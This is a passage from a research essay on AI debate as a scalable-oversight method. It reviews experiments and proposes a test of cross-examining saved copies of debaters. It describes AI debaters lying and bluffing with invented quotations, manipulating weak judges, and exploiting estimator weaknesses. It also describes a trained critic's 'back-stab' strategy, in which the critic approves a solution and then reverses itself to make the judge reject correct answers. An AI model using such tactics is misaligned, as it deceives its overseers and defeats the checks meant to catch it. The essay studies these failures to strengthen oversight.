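An examiner therefore shouldn't expect a copy to confess. If each of ten copies independently gave up the lie 20% of the time, at least one would do so in 89% of cases. But the copies' answers may be far from independent, because copies might give up some lies under almost any question and others under none. Questions about meaning are more promising than "Is that true?", because a dishonest copy can easily tell that it should answer yes to "Is that true?" but can't easily tell which meaning of "displacement" is safe.

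Software like the statistical program could also check frozen copies' answers for signs of lying, without the judge reading any of them. However, Pacchiardi and colleagues did not test the program on lies that a model had learned through reinforcement learning. If debaters lost points whenever the program flagged them, training would strongly favor answers that it does not flag.

### Questions from the judge

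In other experiments, the judge asks the questions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue over questions about science fiction stories that the judge could not read. In the interactive version, the judge could add a comment or question to the transcript after each round, and both debaters could read it.

Human judges were right in 88% of debates, compared with 60% when they guessed from the question alone. They were right 78% of the time in consultancy, where a single model argues to the judge without an opponent. Letting the judge ask questions during a debate did not change accuracy, which surprised the researchers because questions let judges raise whatever they are most unsure about.

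This null result is weak evidence about frozen copies. The debater that answered had seen the full transcript and knew what worried the judge. The judge had not read the story and so could not tell where a lie might be, whereas an examiner in a debate knows the material and can ask about a specific weak point. The most common cause of wrong verdicts was also that the debater on the correct side had chosen poor quotations from the story, which clarifying a word would not fix.

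Letting a weak judge ask questions can even make oversight worse. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) tested several formats on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They measured how much better a model scored by arguing for the true answer than for a false one. Debate did best on this measure. Consultancy, in which the judge could converse with the model, did worse than showing the judge one argument with no conversation, and worse than having the judge answer alone. They suspect that the conversation gave the model more opportunities to manipulate the judge.

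Judges also questioned a lone model in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) and in work by Carro and colleagues. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, Carro and colleagues found no significant difference in final accuracy between this format and debate.

| Experiment | Who asked | What the questioned model could see |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | A model that also judged | Its claim and all earlier questions and answers |
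| Pacchiardi and colleagues | The researchers, from a fixed list | The conversation up to the lie and one question |
| Khan and colleagues | The judge | The story and the whole debate so far |
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | The judge | The whole conversation so far |

### What the main debate experiments did instead

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that early debate experiments focused on reading comprehension, with the text hidden from the judge. More recent ones mostly use mathematics, code and logic, where one model proposes a solution and another criticizes it. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, for example, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal let the critic decide whether to agree with the solution. None of the formats in the following table gives the debaters a turn to question each other.

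| Experiment | What the debaters did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | Each wrote one argument without seeing the other's | Training the judge raised its accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7% |
| The July 2026 training runs on competition mathematics | Proposal and critique, or those two plus a rebuttal and a final critique | Proposals became more accurate, but the judge rejected more correct ones |
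| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Proposal and critique, sometimes with a rebuttal | Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic |
| Elasky and colleagues | Proposal, a critic that could agree or disagree, then rebuttals | Debate beat consultancy for five of eight combinations of task and models |
| Arcadia Alignment | Proposal and critique, sometimes with a rebuttal | Adding a critic usually helped, but optimizing it made no clear difference |

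In Anthropic's 2023 experiments, the debaters wrote separately because earlier models had often failed to engage with their opponents. The experiments used 1,586 questions for training and 500 others for testing. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67% accuracy, and training the judge on correct answers raised the benefit of reading arguments from 6 to almost 11 percentage points. Each accuracy figure averages over the same set of debaters, so better arguments did not cause the increase. Like frozen copies, these debaters could not fit their words to an attack they had not seen, but unlike with frozen copies, nobody could ask them what they meant.

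Google DeepMind's training runs provide the best evidence that a chance to reply protects a weak judge. The team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic often bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. When the proposer could answer the critique, the judge focused on the mathematics again, and accuracy rose almost to the level of debate with the normal judge. Because the proposer wrote the solution, it can expose an invented quotation without questioning the critic. It would need a frozen copy of the critic to question only if they disagreed about what the critic had meant.

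The same runs also give a reason not to rely on instructions. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and criticize only significant flaws, while another told it to make the strongest case against the solution. After training, both versions produced the same quibbling critic. An instruction telling frozen copies to answer candidly would probably lose its effect in the same way if evasive answers won debates.

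Elasky and colleagues found that judges often followed the critic even when it was wrong. For one pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of this gap may be because critics make more mistakes on harder questions. But an examiner that quotes a frozen copy to such a judge may win just by sounding critical, regardless of what the quotation shows.

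Arcadia Alignment tested whether debate helped only because it used more computing by letting the proposer reason for as many tokens as the longest debate contained. Debate was more accurate on coding problems and visual puzzles, but extra reasoning was more accurate on formal proofs. Cross-examination needs the same check, because ten copies can produce a lot of extra text.

It is still unclear whether an examiner needs training. Arcadia Alignment's result with selected critiques, mentioned earlier, suggests that a prompt may be enough. In Google DeepMind's preliminary runs, however, debate with an untrained critic was no better than having no critic. The results may differ because Arcadia Alignment selected the best of a limited number of outputs, while Google DeepMind trained the proposer for many steps, giving it more time to learn to get past a fixed critic.

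*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports a more discouraging result for prover-estimator debate. Guan and Hou trained language model agents on long-text reasoning tasks, with rewards that closely followed the theory. The agents learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou conclude that an incentive to be truthful under ideal play doesn't guarantee that training will produce truthful play. The argument that frozen copies force debaters to commit to a meaning also depends on the debaters learning to respond to an incentive, so it could fail in the same way.

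### The critic that changed sides

In the longer format of the July 2026 runs, the critic wrote once before the proposer's rebuttal and once after it. During training, it learned to agree at first that the solution appeared correct, then contradict itself in its last turn by declaring the solution "INCORRECT". The researchers called this the back-stab strategy.

Although the judge, a small model (Llama 3.1 8B), could read both statements, it rejected more and more correct solutions, and its agreement with the true answers fell sharply after the first 50 training steps. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, its rejections of correct solutions also increased, but more slowly and by less. The main results come from one random seed (one starting point for the random choices in training), although the researchers saw similar behavior in other runs.

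The strategy probably works because of the order of turns. An approving first critique gives the proposer nothing to rebut, and by the time the critic attacks, the proposer has no turn left. So although the contradiction was in the transcript, neither debater pointed it out. In cross-examination, by contrast, the examiner quotes two incompatible answers and explains why the difference matters.

The judge may not have connected two statements separated by a rebuttal, or the emphatic language may have influenced it. It may also have noticed the reversal and disregarded it, which would have been partly reasonable, because a critic's reversal doesn't show whether a solution is correct. The critic could have found a real error on a second reading.

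The main lesson for operators is that a contradiction in the transcript may have no effect unless someone points it out. This is another reason to show conflicting statements side by side. The examiner should also get a turn after the opponent's last substantive statement, or the opponent can wait until then to reverse its position.

These runs cannot show whether frozen copies would help, because the judge could already see the critic's reversal. A copy of the critic saved after its first critique would only have repeated that the solution looked correct. Cross-examination also looks for contradictions that are more closely tied to the argument than this reversal was. If "displacement" means only the ice, the step from displacement to spill fails, whatever the judge thinks of the debater who made it. A judge that ignores a critic's reversal might still respond to such a contradiction.

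A small test could narrow down the explanation. The researchers published transcripts for 20 questions at six points in training. Someone could take the debates with a back-stab and show the same judge three versions of each:

- the original transcript;
- the transcript with the critic's two statements printed side by side at the end;
- the transcript with an extra turn in which the proposer points out the reversal.

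If the judge accepted more correct solutions in the second version, it had probably failed to connect the two statements. If only the third version helped, the judge needed an explanation of why the statements mattered. The test requires no training and only a few hundred calls to a small model.

### An experiment to test the frozen copy

Testing the rule itself requires comparing debates that are identical until the questioning starts. The following design is a proposal. Debater A argues for a wrong answer using a phrase with two meanings, as in the iceberg example. Debater B attacks one step and A replies. The experimenters save the debate at this point and continue it under three conditions:

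| Condition | Who answers B's question | What the answering model has read |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Current opponent | Ten separate runs of A | The whole debate so far |
| Frozen copy | Ten separate runs of A | The debate up to A's original statement |

B has to ask late, after someone has attacked A's statement. If B asked right after the statement, the current opponent and the frozen copy would have read the same text, and there would be nothing to compare. After asking, B may keep attacking the same step or switch to the other one. B should have the same choice in the condition without questions, or the experiment would partly measure the benefit of switching.

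B writes its question once, and the experimenters send the same wording to the frozen and current opponents, collecting ten answers in each condition. Comparing ten frozen answers with only one current answer would mix up the effect of the cut with the effect of asking more often. With equal numbers, the only planned difference is whether the model has read the text between A's statement and B's question.

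The judge should see the answers in the same layout in both conditions and should not know which kind of model gave them. Otherwise, the label "saved copy" might make an answer more convincing. A later experiment could add the label and measure its effect.

To keep compute equal, the debaters in the condition without questions should get extra private reasoning. If each of ten copies reasons for 2,000 tokens and answers in 50, together they write 20,500 tokens, so each debater could have about 10,000 more. This is better than adding another round of arguments, which would give the judge more to read. The current opponent's input is also slightly longer than the frozen copy's, so the frozen condition should get a little extra reasoning to make up the difference.

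The number of debates needed depends on the size of the effect the experimenters want to detect. If the judge's verdict differs between two conditions in 30% of debates, it takes about 230 debates per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in accuracy at the usual 5% significance level. A 5-point difference takes about 940. These figures assume independent debates, so experimenters would need more if they reused each physics problem several times.

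The experiment should include an equal number of sound arguments, with a dishonest B asking the questions. A rule that exposes dishonest debaters but also makes honest ones contradict themselves could leave accuracy unchanged or lower it, so the results for flawed and sound arguments should be reported separately. With 240 arguments of each kind, the added computing for all three conditions would cost about $600 at current Claude Opus 5.5 prices, not counting the debates or the judge.

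If questioning frozen copies leads to better verdicts than questioning the current opponent, freezing the copies helps. If both help equally, operators can question the current opponent and don't need to store snapshots. If neither helps, the experimenters should look at the answers before concluding that the rule doesn't work. If the current opponent's answers are no more convenient for A than the frozen copy's, A had probably settled on one meaning or never exploited the ambiguity, so the debates were not a fair test. If the frozen copies contradict A but the verdicts don't improve, the problem lies with the judge or with how B used the answers.

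Prompted models may not exploit ambiguity on their own, so A's instructions should tell it to keep both meanings available. This test favors the rule, since trained debaters may find subtler tricks. If frozen copies can't expose a debater that follows such a crude plan, there is little reason to pay for training runs with them.

A model judge is enough for the first round. Human judges would need up to 120 hours to assess 240 flawed arguments under three conditions, at the original limit of ten minutes per judgment. Each person should see a given argument in only one condition, because a judge who has spotted the flaw can't forget it.
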